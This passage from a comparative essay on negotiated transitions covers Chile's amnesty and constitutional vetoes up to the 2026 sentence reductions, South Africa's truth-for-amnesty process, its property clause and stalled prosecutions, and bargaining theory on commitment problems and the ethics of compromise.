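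In July 1999, however, the Supreme Court held that the amnesty did not apply to the cases of 19 victims of the "Caravan of Death", a military operation that killed or abducted 75 people in northern Chile in October 1973. Nobody had found the 19 bodies, so the court held that it could not legally certify their deaths. Five officers faced charges of aggravated kidnapping.

Pinochet's arrest in London, nine months before that ruling, helps explain the change. He had left the army command in March 1998 and taken a Senate seat for life, and in October British police detained him on Garzón's warrant. Chile's elected government wanted him back and argued that Chilean courts should judge him, which was hard to sustain while those courts closed every case. But the arrest cannot be the whole explanation, because the Supreme Court had reopened a disappearance case a few weeks earlier, in September 1998,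 after a judicial reform brought in new judges. Britain sent Pinochet home on health grounds in 2000. Chilean judges stripped him of his immunity as a senator and indicted him, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

The kidnapping doctrine let cases proceed despite the amnesty without denying that the amnesty was valid. It did not help families who had already buried their dead, because those killings had ended within the decree's dates. It also gave perpetrators a reason to keep quiet, since finding a body could turn a continuing kidnapping into a murder covered by the amnesty. In January 2001 the armed forces gave President Lagos information on 200 victims and said most had been thrown into the sea, rivers or lakes. This information could help families, but it could also help the defence if a court believed it.

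After the Inter-American Court ruled against Decree Law 2191 in the Almonacid case in 2006, Chilean judges increasingly treated the dictatorship's killings as crimes against humanity, which no amnesty or time limit could cover. They then convicted several hundred former agents. The decree no longer prevents trials, though Congress never repealed it.

Spain's amnesty, which an elected parliament passed, has held. Chile's was easier to attack because it came from the dictatorship, so judges did not have to overrule a democratic legislature. The 1989 constitutional amendment on treaties gave courts a legal basis for setting it aside. Chilean families had also filed hundreds of complaints while the dictatorship was still in power, so there were old cases to reopen when the judges changed their minds.

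### How the constitutional vetoes fell

In 2005 Congress removed the appointed and life senators and put the commanders back under the president's authority. Lagos, by then president, replaced Pinochet's signature on the constitution with his own. The right had blocked such changes for fifteen years and had gained from doing so. It gave in when the veto that the unelected seats provided was about to pass to the Concertación, whose presidents had begun to fill some of those seats and were entitled to sit for life after leaving office.

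The two-seat system lasted ten years longer. Parties on both sides had come to accept it, and it protected their sitting members against newcomers. These included the Communists, who won no seats in Congress until they joined a Concertación list in 2009. In 2015 Congress replaced the system with larger districts and proportional representation, which Chileans first used in 2017.

The constitution that remained was very different from Pinochet's. *If You Can Fix It, Why Replace it*, a reply to the political scientist George Tsebelis, counts 43 amendments since the return of democracy. Many Chileans still wanted to replace it because it came from the dictatorship.

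In October 2019, a rise in Santiago's metro fare set off the largest protests in decades. Fernández Cañueto (2021), in *Chile*, traces the anger and the demand for a new constitution to the country's constitutional history since the dictatorship. The political parties agreed to a plebiscite, and in October 2020 about 78 per cent voted for a new constitution. An elected convention dominated by the left and independents wrote a draft, which 62 per cent of voters rejected on 4 September 2022. Alemán and Navia (2023), in *Chile's Failed Constitution*, argue that the proposal was too radical for most Chileans and that the convention's inexperienced members made too many mistakes. A second elected body, where the far right was the largest group, wrote another draft. WQLN (2023) reported before the vote that many people considered this draft worse than the constitution in force, and about 56 per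 cent rejected it on 17 December 2023.

These votes do not show that Chileans came to approve of what Pinochet had done. In 2020 they voted by a large majority to replace his constitution, and they later rejected two specific drafts. But the old text stayed in force whenever a draft failed, so its opponents had to agree on something better, while its defenders needed only a majority against each proposal. Congress had also made the constitution easier to change in August 2022, when it lowered the threshold for amendments to four-sevenths of each chamber. This removed one of the last practical obstacles the regime had left.

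### Pardons and sentence cuts in 2026

José Antonio Kast, a defender of Pinochet's government, became president in March 2026. His supporters expected him to pardon the former soldiers and policemen imprisoned for the dictatorship's crimes. At a public meeting in Copiapó on 15 May, a man asked him when these "heroes" would go free. Kast answered that he had never promised to pardon them all, would consider requests one by one and had so far pardoned nobody, according to Chilevisión's *Pdte. Kast sobre condenados por violaciones a los DDHH* (2026).

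News reports often discuss these prisoners alongside police officers and soldiers convicted of offences against demonstrators in 2019. Those offences took place under an elected government, four decades after the period the amnesty covers, and none of the transition's concessions apply to them. A pardon in those cases would raise questions about policing in a democracy, but it would not be evidence of whether the bargain of 1989 still protects the old regime.

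Some people imprisoned for the dictatorship's crimes received shorter sentences, a less visible benefit than a pardon. Chilean law allows a sentence to be reduced for good conduct once the prisoner has served half of it. In October 2026 the news site Interferencia revealed that the justice ministry had granted such reductions to 56 people convicted of sexual offences against minors. El Mostrador's *No eran únicamente 56 casos de delitos sexuales* (2026) reported that the ministry had also shortened three sentences for aggravated kidnapping or torture, two of them for inmates of Punta Peuco. At least one of these three reductions had been granted months before it became public.

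On 20 May 2026 the ministry cut 19 months from the sentence of César Acuña, a former secret police agent held in Colina I prison, according to El Ciudadano's *Legal Experts Highlight Impunity Over Reduced Sentences for Human Rights Violators* (2026). In 2017 the Supreme Court had sentenced him to ten years and a day for abducting five members of an armed opposition group, who disappeared in September 1987. The amnesty decree could not have covered him because the crimes took place nine years after it. Francisco Bustos, a lawyer for the families, called the reduction "a measure of impunity" and noted that Acuña had not received the maximum sentence.

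The justice minister, Fernando Rabat, who had defended Pinochet in a 2004 case about public money, confirmed the two sentence reductions at Punta Peuco. He said that governments of different parties had granted the same benefit to military prisoners for twenty years. As he recalled, only Gabriel Boric's left-wing government had refused every request, and the Supreme Court had reversed it at least four times. El Mostrador's *Es cierto* (2026) noted that he did not identify the rulings. When journalists asked the Supreme Court's president, Gloria Ana Chevesich, whether the court had a uniform position supporting the decrees, she avoided confirming it, according to La República's *El Gobierno de Kast justifica la decisión de rebajar la condena* (2026).

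Rabat's claim that the law left him no choice is weakest in Acuña's case. The day before that decree, the Santiago Appeals Court ordered the ministry to answer Acuña's request but did not tell it what to answer. Still, if Rabat is right about the earlier reversals, a minister who refuses every military prisoner's request may lose some of those cases in court.

The ministry announced on 23 October that it was suspending new reductions. It later explained that the suspension applied only to sexual offences against minors, according to El Mostrador's *Revelan que ministro Rabat firmó nueva rebaja de condena pese a anunciar* (2026), so prisoners convicted of the dictatorship's crimes could still apply. The government also planned to cut the 2027 budget of the national search for the disappeared, which Boric had promoted, according to an AFP report in El Financiero, *Gobierno de Kast rebajó penas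 a presos por violaciones de derechos humanos*. The planned cut may matter more than a 19-month sentence reduction to families who still have not recovered their relatives' bodies.

Opposition deputies tried to impeach Rabat on three charges, one of which concerned crimes against humanity, according to Diario Financiero's *Gobierno ordena sus filas y salva a Rabat de la acusación constitucional*. Deputies voted 75 to 69 for impeachment on 30 November, but nine abstentions defeated it, Cooperativa reported in *Cámara Baja rechazó la acusación constitucional contra el ministro Fernando Rabat* (2026). Rabat kept his post and said he would work to repeal the law on sentence reductions, according to La Prensa Austral's *Rabat reconoce “tranquilidad, pero no satisfacción” tras rechazo de la acusación constitucional* (2026).

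Congress is considering two proposals that would affect the military prisoners in opposite ways. A Senate committee has approved the outline of a bill that would abolish sentence reductions for good conduct for all prisoners but keep parole, according to CNN Chile's *Comisión de Seguridad del Senado aprobó moción que deroga el sistema*. A separate commutation bill would allow elderly or seriously ill prisoners to finish their sentences at home. Relatives of victims oppose it because many of the men at Punta Peuco are elderly and seriously ill. If Congress abolishes the reductions, prisoners sentenced under the present law are likely to argue that the change cannot apply to them retroactively.

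## South Africa: amnesty for truth, and a protected property order

South Africa's negotiators also let the old order keep a great deal, but they agreed to share power with it only for a fixed number of years. The parliament elected in 1994 granted perpetrators amnesty only if they confessed. The constitution protects property indefinitely but also imposes a duty to reform land ownership, and South Africans are still arguing in court about how to reconcile the two.

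### The talks and Slovo's sunset clause

President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC) on 2 February 1990 and released Nelson Mandela nine days later. De Klerk's National Party had governed since 1948 and built apartheid, which denied the black majority the vote and reserved most of the land for whites. The ANC suspended its armed struggle that August, and formal talks opened in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA).

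CODESA's second session ended in deadlock in May 1992, mainly over the majority that an elected assembly would need to adopt a constitution. A higher threshold would give the National Party more power to block the text. According to South African History Online, the ANC withdrew its last compromise offer and turned to mass protest. The site also quotes the negotiator Joe Slovo, who worried that the public saw those in the talks as "a mysterious cabal". The ANC broke off negotiations in June after a massacre in the township of Boipatong, while political violence was killing thousands. On 26 September, De Klerk and Mandela signed the *Record of Understanding* (1992), which opened the way for talks to resume.

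Slovo was a leader of the South African Communist Party, an ally of the ANC, and had helped command the ANC's guerrilla army. *Negotiations*, his article in *African Communist* (Slovo, 1992), proposed a sunset clause that would oblige the new government to share power for a set number of years. He also wanted to honour civil servants' existing contracts or compensate them for retiring. The Independent reported that members of the old order could receive amnesties where necessary. That November, The Spectator (1992) reported that he had publicly accepted that the negotiators would have to understand the fears of whites, including the police and the army, and accommodate those fears within limits.

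In his interview with The Independent, Slovo reasoned that neither side had won the long confrontation, so neither could expect the other to surrender in negotiations. He bargained from the balance of power without treating it as just. He judged a concession by whether it would permanently block further progress, so a temporary concession could be acceptable even if the people who benefited had no right to it.

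Some ANC militants called Slovo's proposals "monstrous". Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa* quotes one critic who warned that lenient treatment emboldens repressive armed forces. Slovo replied that he unconditionally rejected permanent power-sharing. The ANC leadership adopted the core of his plan in November 1992, and by February 1993 the two sides had agreed on a five-year government of national unity.

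Under the rules they wrote, a party with 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of cabinet posts, and a party with 80 could name a deputy president. Smaller parties had no veto in cabinet. In April 1994 the ANC won 252 seats and the National Party 82, just enough to make De Klerk a deputy president. His party left the government in June 1996, three years before the arrangement was due to end. Civil servants kept their jobs and pensions.

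### One constitution to reach the election, another to replace it

De Klerk's government did not want the constitution written by an assembly that the ANC would dominate, and the ANC did not want it written by unelected negotiators. They faced a commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that the other side will have no reason to keep once power has shifted. The ANC could promise in 1993 to respect minorities and courts, then win an election and write a constitution that broke that promise.

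The negotiators divided the writing of a new constitution into two stages. They drafted an interim constitution, which the last apartheid parliament passed in December 1993, and attached 34 principles to it. The new parliament, sitting as a Constitutional Assembly, would then write the final text and pass it by a two-thirds majority. That text could not take effect until a new Constitutional Court certified that it complied with the principles.

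In September 1996 the court refused to certify the first draft of the constitution, partly because the draft gave the provinces too little power and made the bill of rights too easy to amend. The judges also objected to a clause that would have put the amnesty law beyond constitutional challenge. The Assembly revised the text, and the court certified it in December.

The principles bound only the drafters, and after certification nobody could invoke them against a later amendment. Pinochet's appointed senators, by contrast, could keep blocking laws. The National Party had secured a say in the design of the new state, with judges to enforce it, but no permanent power to block what an elected majority might do later.

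### How a perpetrator obtained amnesty

The interim constitution's closing passage, on national unity and reconciliation, provides that "amnesty shall be granted" for politically motivated acts committed during the conflicts of the past. It leaves the procedure to parliament and does not mention confession. De Klerk's side therefore secured a promise of amnesty before the election, and the elected parliament later decided what perpetrators had to do to receive it. The 1996 constitution kept the promise in force, as noted in the truth commission's final report (reproduced by South African History Online).

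Parliament set the conditions for amnesty in the Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act of 1995. The Act also created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which Archbishop Desmond Tutu chaired. One of its committees investigated abuses and heard victims, another recommended reparations, and a third, led by a judge, decided who received amnesty.

Perpetrators had to apply individually and specify the acts they wanted amnesty for. The acts had to have been committed within a set period, which began on 1 March 1960, three weeks before the police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville. The period originally ended on 6 December 1993, but parliament later extended it to 10 May 1994, the day of Mandela's inauguration, according to the part of the commission's report published by SABC, the national broadcaster.

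The committee first had to decide whether an act had a political objective, and the applicant's word was not enough. The members considered his motive, the gravity of the act, its target, whether an organisation had ordered or approved it, and whether it was proportionate to the aim. They had to refuse anyone who had acted for personal gain or out of malice, although a paid informer could still qualify. The applicant also had to disclose all the relevant facts, but he did not have to apologise.

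A successful applicant could no longer be prosecuted for the act. Any trial under way became void, a prisoner serving a sentence for it went free, and the state erased the conviction from its records. The victim's family could no longer sue him or the state that had employed him, but they kept any damages a court had already awarded against him. His amnesty did not cover his accomplices, who had to apply for their own.

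Just over 7,100 people applied for amnesty. According to a widely quoted tally from late 2000, before the committee had finished, it had granted 849 applications and refused 5,392. Later counts put the number granted nearer 1,200. Most of those refused were ordinary prisoners whose crimes had no political aim, so the high refusal rate is a poor measure of how strictly the committee treated political killers.

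Fewer than 300 of the amnesty applicants had served in the old regime's security forces, and only a few dozen of those were soldiers. Two trials in 1996 help explain why more police than soldiers applied. Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, was convicted of murder that August, and many of his former colleagues then applied. In October a court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, and other senior officers of murder. After that, soldiers had less reason to expect a trial, and so less reason to confess in return for amnesty.

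### The families who lost in the Constitutional Court

Before the amnesty committee had decided most of its cases, victims' relatives asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the clause that ended liability. They included Nontsikelelo Biko, the widow of Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement who had died in police custody in 1977, and Churchill Mxenge, the brother of Griffiths Mxenge, a lawyer whom a police death squad had murdered in 1981. The Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO), a Black Consciousness party, joined them. The applicants argued that the clause violated everyone's right to have a court settle legal disputes.

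On 25 July 1996, South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled against the families in *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic*. Ismail Mahomed, the court's deputy president, wrote for nine of the ten judges. He accepted that an amnesty "effectively obliterates" the rights of victims. But he held that the interim constitution's closing passage had the same status as the rest of the text, so the constitution itself authorised the exception. That was enough to decide the case, and Mahomed said the wisdom of parliament's choice was not the court's concern.

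He defended the choice anyway, arguing first that it would produce evidence. The police had worked in secret, records were hard to obtain, and many witnesses were dead or unwilling to talk. Without an amnesty, he argued, families would keep an abstract right to see perpetrators prosecuted, but nobody could prove the cases, and the families would never learn what had happened. He reasoned that perpetrators would tell the truth only if they could do so without risking their freedom or their property, so the amnesty had to cover civil claims as well as criminal charges.

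The constitution's closing passage calls it a "historic bridge" between past and future. Mahomed's other argument was that without amnesty this bridge "might never have been erected", because the people whom democracy threatened also had to agree to the constitution. The court heard no evidence on whether they would have accepted less. Mahomed justified amnesty by what it achieved and did not suggest that they had a right to immunity, writing that it would spare them punishment "which they undoubtedly deserve".

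Mahomed had more difficulty explaining why the state should not have to pay damages. He conceded that a policeman who had amnesty himself would often have no reason to hide the truth just because the state might have to pay. He argued instead that resources were scarce and that parliament could prefer to spend them on schools, housing and health care, which would also help the many victims of apartheid who had no legal claim. John Didcott, who wrote separately, could not see why a few people should lose their remedy because many others had none, and nobody had shown the court what the claims would cost. He agreed "rather reluctantly" to uphold the state's immunity, because years of lawsuits would prolong disputes about the past and the closing passage committed the state to reparation.

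The Truth and Reconciliation Commission later relied on the judgment in its *TRC Final Report* to argue that the state had a duty to pay reparations. It had recommended annual payments for six years, but in 2003 the government decided on a single payment of 30,000 rand, far less than the total the commission had proposed.

Mahomed distinguished the South African amnesty from a state "granting itself immunity", and described it as part of a compact in which former victims were well represented. He also stressed that it was not a blanket amnesty, since every applicant had to satisfy the committee. These differences are real, but Mahomed also listed Chile among the countries that had needed an amnesty to establish democracy, even though Pinochet's junta decreed Chile's amnesty twelve years before it left office. Didcott observed that the negotiators were unlikely to have considered an amnesty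 that left out their own organisations or "themselves", so the people who represented the victims in the talks had their own reasons to want immunity.

The committee ruled differently in the cases of the two best-known families. In August 1997 it granted amnesty to three former policemen for murdering Griffiths Mxenge, months after a court had found them guilty. In 1999 it refused amnesty to the policemen who had applied over Biko's death. It did not believe their account, which they still maintained, that he had died by accident after a scuffle. The state could then have prosecuted them, but none of them ever stood trial for his death.

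### What section 25 protects and what it permits

The negotiators included a property clause in the interim constitution, and the Constitutional Assembly rewrote it as section 25 of the final one. The section forbids arbitrary deprivation of property. The state may expropriate property only under a general law, for a public purpose or in the public interest, and subject to compensation. If the owner and the state cannot agree on the amount, a court decides. Because the section is part of the bill of rights, changing it requires the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

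Section 25 also permits a good deal of reform. It expressly counts land reform as a public interest and requires the state to take reasonable steps, within its means, to give citizens fairer access to land. Compensation must be "just and equitable". In setting it, a court must consider how the owner uses the property, how the owner acquired it, its market value, what the state invested in it and why the state is taking it. Because market value is only one of these factors, the constitution does not promise owners the market price.

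People who lost property through racially discriminatory laws after 19 June 1913 can claim it back or receive other redress. The Natives Land Act took effect on that date and initially confined black landowners to about 7 per cent of the country. White settlers had already taken much of the land by conquest, and the right to restitution does not cover those losses.

Suppose that the state removed one family from a farm in 1950 and sold the land cheaply to another. Under the constitution, the second family keeps its title unless someone makes a claim or the state intervenes. If the state expropriates the farm, the court must consider how the family acquired it, and may award less than market value on that basis.

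Courts have used this freedom cautiously. In the 2016 Msiza case, the Land Claims Court set compensation for a farm at 1.5 million rand, 300,000 below its market value. The Supreme Court of Appeal restored the full 1.8 million the following year. Governments were also cautious, and for years they bought most land for redistribution from willing sellers at market prices, although section 25 allowed them to expropriate it. Owners therefore benefited from the decisions of courts and governments as well as from the text of the constitution.

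### The Expropriation Act

The ANC tried in 2021 to amend section 25 to expressly allow expropriation without compensation. On 7 December the proposal fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Democratic Alliance (DA), which defends property rights, voted against it, and so did the Economic Freedom Fighters, who wanted to go further and put land in state custody.

Parliament then passed an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which replaces an apartheid-era law of 1975. President Cyril Ramaphosa, who had been the ANC's chief negotiator in the early 1990s, signed it in January 2025, according to The Citizen's *High Court showdown* (2026). Briefly News' *Back in court* (2026) dates the signing to 23 January, though Hawker's *Unpacked* (2026) reports that the president's delay in making the signing public has become an issue in court.

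Section 12(3) of the Act states that it may be just and equitable to pay nothing for land that the state expropriates in the public interest. It gives four examples:

- land that the owner leaves unused, mainly in the hope that its price will rise;
- land that a public body does not need and acquired for nothing;
- land that the owner has abandoned;
- land worth no more than the state has already spent on it through investment or subsidy.

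The list is not exhaustive, so other land could qualify, but an ordinary working farm fits none of the four examples unless public money accounts for its whole value. According to The Citizen, Tembeka Ngcukaitobi, the advocate who reduced the compensation in the Msiza case as an acting judge, thinks the country should have passed a law to redistribute land earlier, when it adopted the final constitution.

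The DA sits in a coalition government with the ANC but has joined AfriForum, a group that campaigns mainly for Afrikaners, and the Institute of Race Relations in asking the courts to strike down parts of the Act. They argue that parliament did not follow the required procedure and that taking property for little or no compensation violates section 25, according to Briefly News' *Three political parties back in court to challenge the Expropriation Act*.

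Three judges of the Western Cape High Court began five days of hearings on the Expropriation Act on 3 August 2026. AfriForum argued that section 25 of the constitution has no category of expropriation without compensation, George Herald's *Expropriation Act case* (2026) reported. Ramaphosa's counsel, Ngwako Maenetje, answered that the constitution already lets judges decide what compensation is just and equitable, and that this may sometimes be zero, according to Briefly News' *Expropriation Act is constitutionally sound*. The judges must decide whether a court can ever set an owner's compensation at zero. If it cannot, the constitution guarantees some payment even to an owner whose land gained all its value from public subsidy.

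No judgment had been reported by late November. In a related dispute, the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled on 29 May 2026 that the city of Tshwane had no legal power to expropriate land occupied by people it was supposed to rehouse, according to Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order*. That ruling protects owners against expropriation without legal authority but does not settle whether compensation can be nil.

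### The prosecutions that did not follow

The state was supposed to prosecute perpetrators who had not applied for amnesty or had failed to obtain it. The commission passed about 300 cases to the National Prosecuting Authority (NPA), which set up a Priority Crimes Litigation Unit under Anton Ackermann in 2003. South African law sets no time limit on prosecuting murder, so prosecutors did not face the time limits that have stopped many cases in Spain.

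Few cases reached court. In December 2005 the National Prosecuting Authority amended its policy to let prosecutors decline to charge people even when there was enough evidence. They could consider whether a suspect had disclosed everything, whether he had acted for political reasons and whether a trial might harm reconciliation. These criteria resembled the amnesty test, but officials would apply them in private, to people who had not sought amnesty through the public process or had been refused it.

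Widows of the Cradock Four, activists whom security policemen murdered in 1985, challenged the policy. So did Thembi Nkadimeng, whose sister Nokuthula Simelane disappeared after the police abducted her in 1983. In December 2008 the High Court in Pretoria agreed that the policy recreated the expired amnesty without its safeguards, and struck it down.

President Thabo Mbeki had meanwhile started a separate procedure to pardon prisoners who said their crimes had been political. In a case brought by organisations that work with victims, the Constitutional Court of South Africa (2010) held that the president had to hear the victims before he decided. Courts twice stopped the government from granting, outside the amnesty process, freedom from punishment that the commission would have granted only in exchange for public disclosure.

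Even without a formal policy against prosecution, most cases made no progress. In 1971 the police threw the activist Ahmed Timol from the tenth floor of their Johannesburg headquarters and claimed that he had jumped. An inquest in 2017 found that they had killed him, and the NPA charged João Rodrigues, the last officer to see him alive. Two courts refused Rodrigues's request to stop the case, and judges also called for an inquiry into political interference. He died in 2021 without a verdict, according to Daily Maverick's *Restless ghosts* (2026). Some cases can still succeed. In July 2025 a court sentenced Johan Marais, a former policeman, to 15 years for murdering the student leader Caiphas Nyoka in 1987.

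This failure weakens the reasoning in AZAPO. Mahomed upheld the amnesty partly because perpetrators had to tell the truth to get it. But most of those who kept quiet were never tried, so for them the conditional amnesty worked much like a blanket one. A policeman who stayed silent and was never tried was as free as one who confessed in front of his victim's widow, and he did not have to answer her questions.

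### The Khampepe Commission

Families of victims took the government to court over the delays. Ramaphosa agreed in a settlement to appoint a commission of inquiry, according to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa extends Khampepe Commission term to December 2026*. He established it in May 2025 under Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge, to find out whether anyone had tried to stop the investigation or prosecution of the TRC's cases.

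Lukhanyo Calata, whose father Fort was one of the Cradock Four, has given evidence that John Jeffery, then deputy justice minister, told him in 2017 that the absence of prosecutions was part of the negotiated settlement. Calata recalled him calling it "the price that had to be paid". Jeffery denied this before the commission and also denied that the government had decided not to prosecute, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. If Calata's account is correct, the ANC's leaders treated the settlement as including a concession that appears in neither the interim constitution nor the 1995 Act.

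Ackermann, who ran the unit responsible for the cases, gave evidence in 2026. In a 2015 affidavit he had described a 2004 attempt to arrest three former policemen for poisoning the clergyman Frank Chikane. He said that a justice ministry official phoned and told him to halt the arrests. Vusi Pikoli, who headed the NPA from 2005 to 2007, has also said under oath that ministers interfered in his work.

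Imtiaz Cajee, Timol's nephew, had long alleged political interference, but he withdrew that claim before the commission, Daily Maverick reported. He now attributes the delays to "deliberate ineptitude" at the NPA, and accused Ackermann himself and two other prosecutors of sabotaging the cases. Godfrey Lebeya, who led the police's priority crimes directorate from 2018 to 2025, said he never received or gave an order to stall a case. He told the commission that his directorate had been working at half its capacity, according to The Citizen's *Ramaphosa extends Khampepe Commission to December*. Ronald Lamola, a former justice minister, testified that the cases had progressed more during his term than under anyone else, according to *Ronald Lamola, the justice minister who lit a fire* (Thamm, 2026).

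*THE NPA SHOULD TAKE FULL RESPONSIBILITY FOR FAILING TRC VICTIMS AND FAMILIES* (Sokutu, 2026) reports that Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, denied any political interference and said the NPA should take responsibility for failing the families. The ANC had a possible motive to discourage prosecutions, because vigorous prosecution of policemen could have led to demands for cases against its own members. In 1999 the amnesty committee refused amnesty to 27 ANC leaders, including Mbeki, because their joint application did not specify what any of them had done. This does not prove that anyone in the ANC interfered, and prosecutors who lacked staff or interest could have let the cases lapse without instructions from a minister.

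Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018, also tried to have Khampepe removed, arguing that her past judicial roles compromised her impartiality. The High Court rejected their application in March 2026 because they had sued a judge without the Chief Justice's permission. The Constitutional Court dismissed their case on 31 August, according to *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe* (Thamm, 2026).

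The commission has not yet reported. Its deadline was 18 December 2026, but on 26 November SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026) announced a third extension because some witnesses had yet to testify. Khampepe now has until 31 March 2027 to finish the inquiry and until 31 May to deliver her report to Ramaphosa.

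## The case for bargaining from the existing balance of power

Defenders of the three settlements argue that a regime backed by an army will hold a free election only if its members expect to be safe if they lose, and that an opposition leader who refuses them that assurance is risking other people's lives. Few of these defenders claim that Franco's policemen or Pinochet's officers deserved to escape trial.

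### Restraining both extremes

O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) made the classic case for this view in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*. They valued political democracy for its own sake and accepted that it might mean forgoing or postponing social justice and economic equality. In their account, the parties to a pact protect each other's vital interests by renouncing violence, promising not to call in the army or mobilize crowds, and agreeing to negotiate again when later disputes arise.

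A military ruler, for example, might restore basic rights and tolerate some open opposition. In exchange, moderates would agree not to cause disruption, press too soon for power or seek punishment for the officers' "excesses". Like Karl, O'Donnell and Schmitter acknowledged the drawback, writing that pacts "move the polity toward democracy by undemocratic means". They thought some transitions could happen without a pact, since a discredited regime may collapse without getting any terms and a strong one may dictate them. But where a pact was possible, they thought it made a viable democracy more likely.

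They also expected pacts to weaken over time. Politicians with guaranteed offices would grow complacent and corrupt, their voters would drift away, and parties outside the pact would gain strength until those inside had to admit them. Karl feared that the guarantees would freeze inequality in place, and was less confident that democracies would outgrow them.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski explained why negotiators have to manage their own allies as well as their opponents. In his account, the regime's reformers can stay with the hardliners or deal with the opposition's moderates, and the moderates can join the radicals or deal with the reformers. An agreed transition requires the reformers and moderates to deal with each other. The reformers must then win over the hardliners or make them powerless, while the moderates must keep the radicals from giving the army a reason to intervene.

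Reformers inside a regime who expect to lose everything at the first free election do better by staying with the hardliners and offering a few concessions. Moderates in the opposition therefore have to offer them terms that leave them a political future. An individual officer also risks his career or his life if he breaks with the regime and too few colleagues follow, but if he stays loyal while enough others leave, he ends up on the losing side. A believable offer of safety gives many officers a reason to leave at the same time.

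Restraint on one side can make restraint easier on the other. When the Spanish Communists accepted the monarchy and the flag in April 1977, they gave Suárez a concession to show the officers who had opposed legalising them. But moderates still need radicals, because the prospect of unrest is part of why reformers agree to talk.

### Why the old regime may not believe a promise

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to a destructive and risky fight. He wrote about states, but the reasoning also applies to a regime and its opponents.

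Suppose that holding power is worth 100, that each side would lose 30 by fighting, whoever won, and that the regime would have a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 60 − 30 = 30 to the regime and 40 − 30 = 10 to the opposition. Any peaceful division that gives the regime at least 30 and the opposition at least 10 is at least as good for both as fighting, so the regime could keep anything from 30 to 90.

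Suppose the opposition offers the lowest of these figures, 30, and the regime hands over the ministries, the police and the budget. The regime's chance of winning a fight then falls to 0.2.

| | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Regime's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value of fighting to the regime | 60 − 30 = 30 | 20 − 30 = −10 |
| Value of fighting to the opposition | 40 − 30 = 10 | 80 − 30 = 50 |

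If the new government breaks its promise and takes everything, the old rulers will give in and get nothing, because fighting would bring an expected loss of 10. A regime that foresees this will refuse to hand over power and will fight while fighting is still worth 30, although both sides would have preferred the bargain. This is the commitment problem. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down into war. The problem can arise even if the opposition's leaders intend to keep their word, because they may lose office to people who never gave it.

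A slower handover solves part of the problem. If the regime's officers keep their commands for some years, so that its chance of winning a fight falls only to 0.4, fighting is still worth 10 to the regime, and it can enforce a promise worth that much. If the chance falls below 0.3, fighting is worth less than nothing, so the old rulers can no longer protect anything by force. Slovo's sunset clause similarly left the old rulers some power during the years when they had most to fear, by keeping the National Party in the cabinet.

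Other concessions protect the regime's share after it has lost its strength. An amnesty benefits the regime's members immediately, and a later parliament may be unable to revoke it, as in Spain, where the constitution forbids retroactive penalties. A veto lets the old regime's representatives block a hostile law without threatening a coup. Sweden's conservatives obtained a similar institutional protection in the early twentieth century. They agreed to let many more men vote in return for proportional representation, which they expected to keep the Liberals and Social Democrats from winning a majority. One bishop said he would accept a wider suffrage if the guarantees were stronger.

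These protections can make the opposition less safe. While the regime's chance of winning is still 0.6, the opposition can enforce only 10 of what the regime has promised it. A ruler who keeps his army through a long handover may also cancel the election at the end. Oppositions therefore ask the regime early on to legalize parties, free prisoners and fix an election date.

The example justifies less than defenders of particular settlements sometimes claim. A division that leaves the regime with 80 is also better for both sides than war, but the danger of war does not make it necessary, since the regime would have accepted 30 if it could trust the promise. Sharing the gains from peace equally is not neutral either. Avoiding war saves 60, and if each side takes half, the regime ends up with 30 + 30 = 60 and the opposition with 10 + 30 = 40. Because their costs of fighting are equal, these shares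 match their chances of winning, so a compromise that looks even-handed reproduces the balance of force.

### The victims of a failed negotiation

The moral argument for bargaining starts with the people who would suffer if it failed. Murphy (2019), in *When does a process of transitional justice qualify as just?*, quotes Mandela on why he wanted talks; he thought military victory was "a distant if not impossible dream" and saw no sense in both sides losing thousands or even millions of lives. According to *Truth without Repentance in South Africa*, he and Tutu also believed that punishing apartheid's leaders could lead to civil war. Chatham House's *Trading justice for truth* (1998) describes a continuing stalemate in which neither side had been defeated, and calls indemnity for both sides a crucial precondition of the relatively peaceful change. Mamdani (2015), in *Beyond Nuremberg*, defends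 the result as "survivors' justice".

A murdered activist's family has a claim to see the killer tried, but a conscript or shopkeeper who would die in a renewed war also has a claim, even though nobody yet knows who that person is. If insisting on trials raised by five percentage points the chance of a war that would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths would rise by 500. Ignoring those deaths because the victims are hypothetical does not make a negotiator more principled than one who counts them.

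However, the family's loss is certain, while the five-point increase is a guess that may rest on warnings from reformers who gained by exaggerating. If the real increase was half a point, the same calculation gives 50 deaths. Fifty deaths would still be serious, but it is much less clear whether they justify immunity for every policeman in the country.

Defenders also argue that a flawed settlement gives victims the means to seek justice later, such as an elected parliament, a free press and judges whom the regime does not appoint. Murphy describes a version of this argument by the philosopher Daniel Weinstock, who thinks people committed to a value can have a principled reason to compromise when refusing would mean not realising that value at all. Her example of someone who refused is Iván Duque, who as president of Colombia objected to the terms of justice in his country's peace agreement,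 unsuccessfully challenged its special court through legal action and cut funding for institutions he disliked. She thought his insistence on full justice risked leaving Colombians with neither justice nor peace.

The three countries give this argument uneven support. Democracy made trials possible in Chile, but it does not guarantee them. Chilean judges eventually convicted several hundred of the dictatorship's agents. Spain has had elected governments and independent courts for more than four decades, yet its courts have convicted no one of torture committed under Franco.

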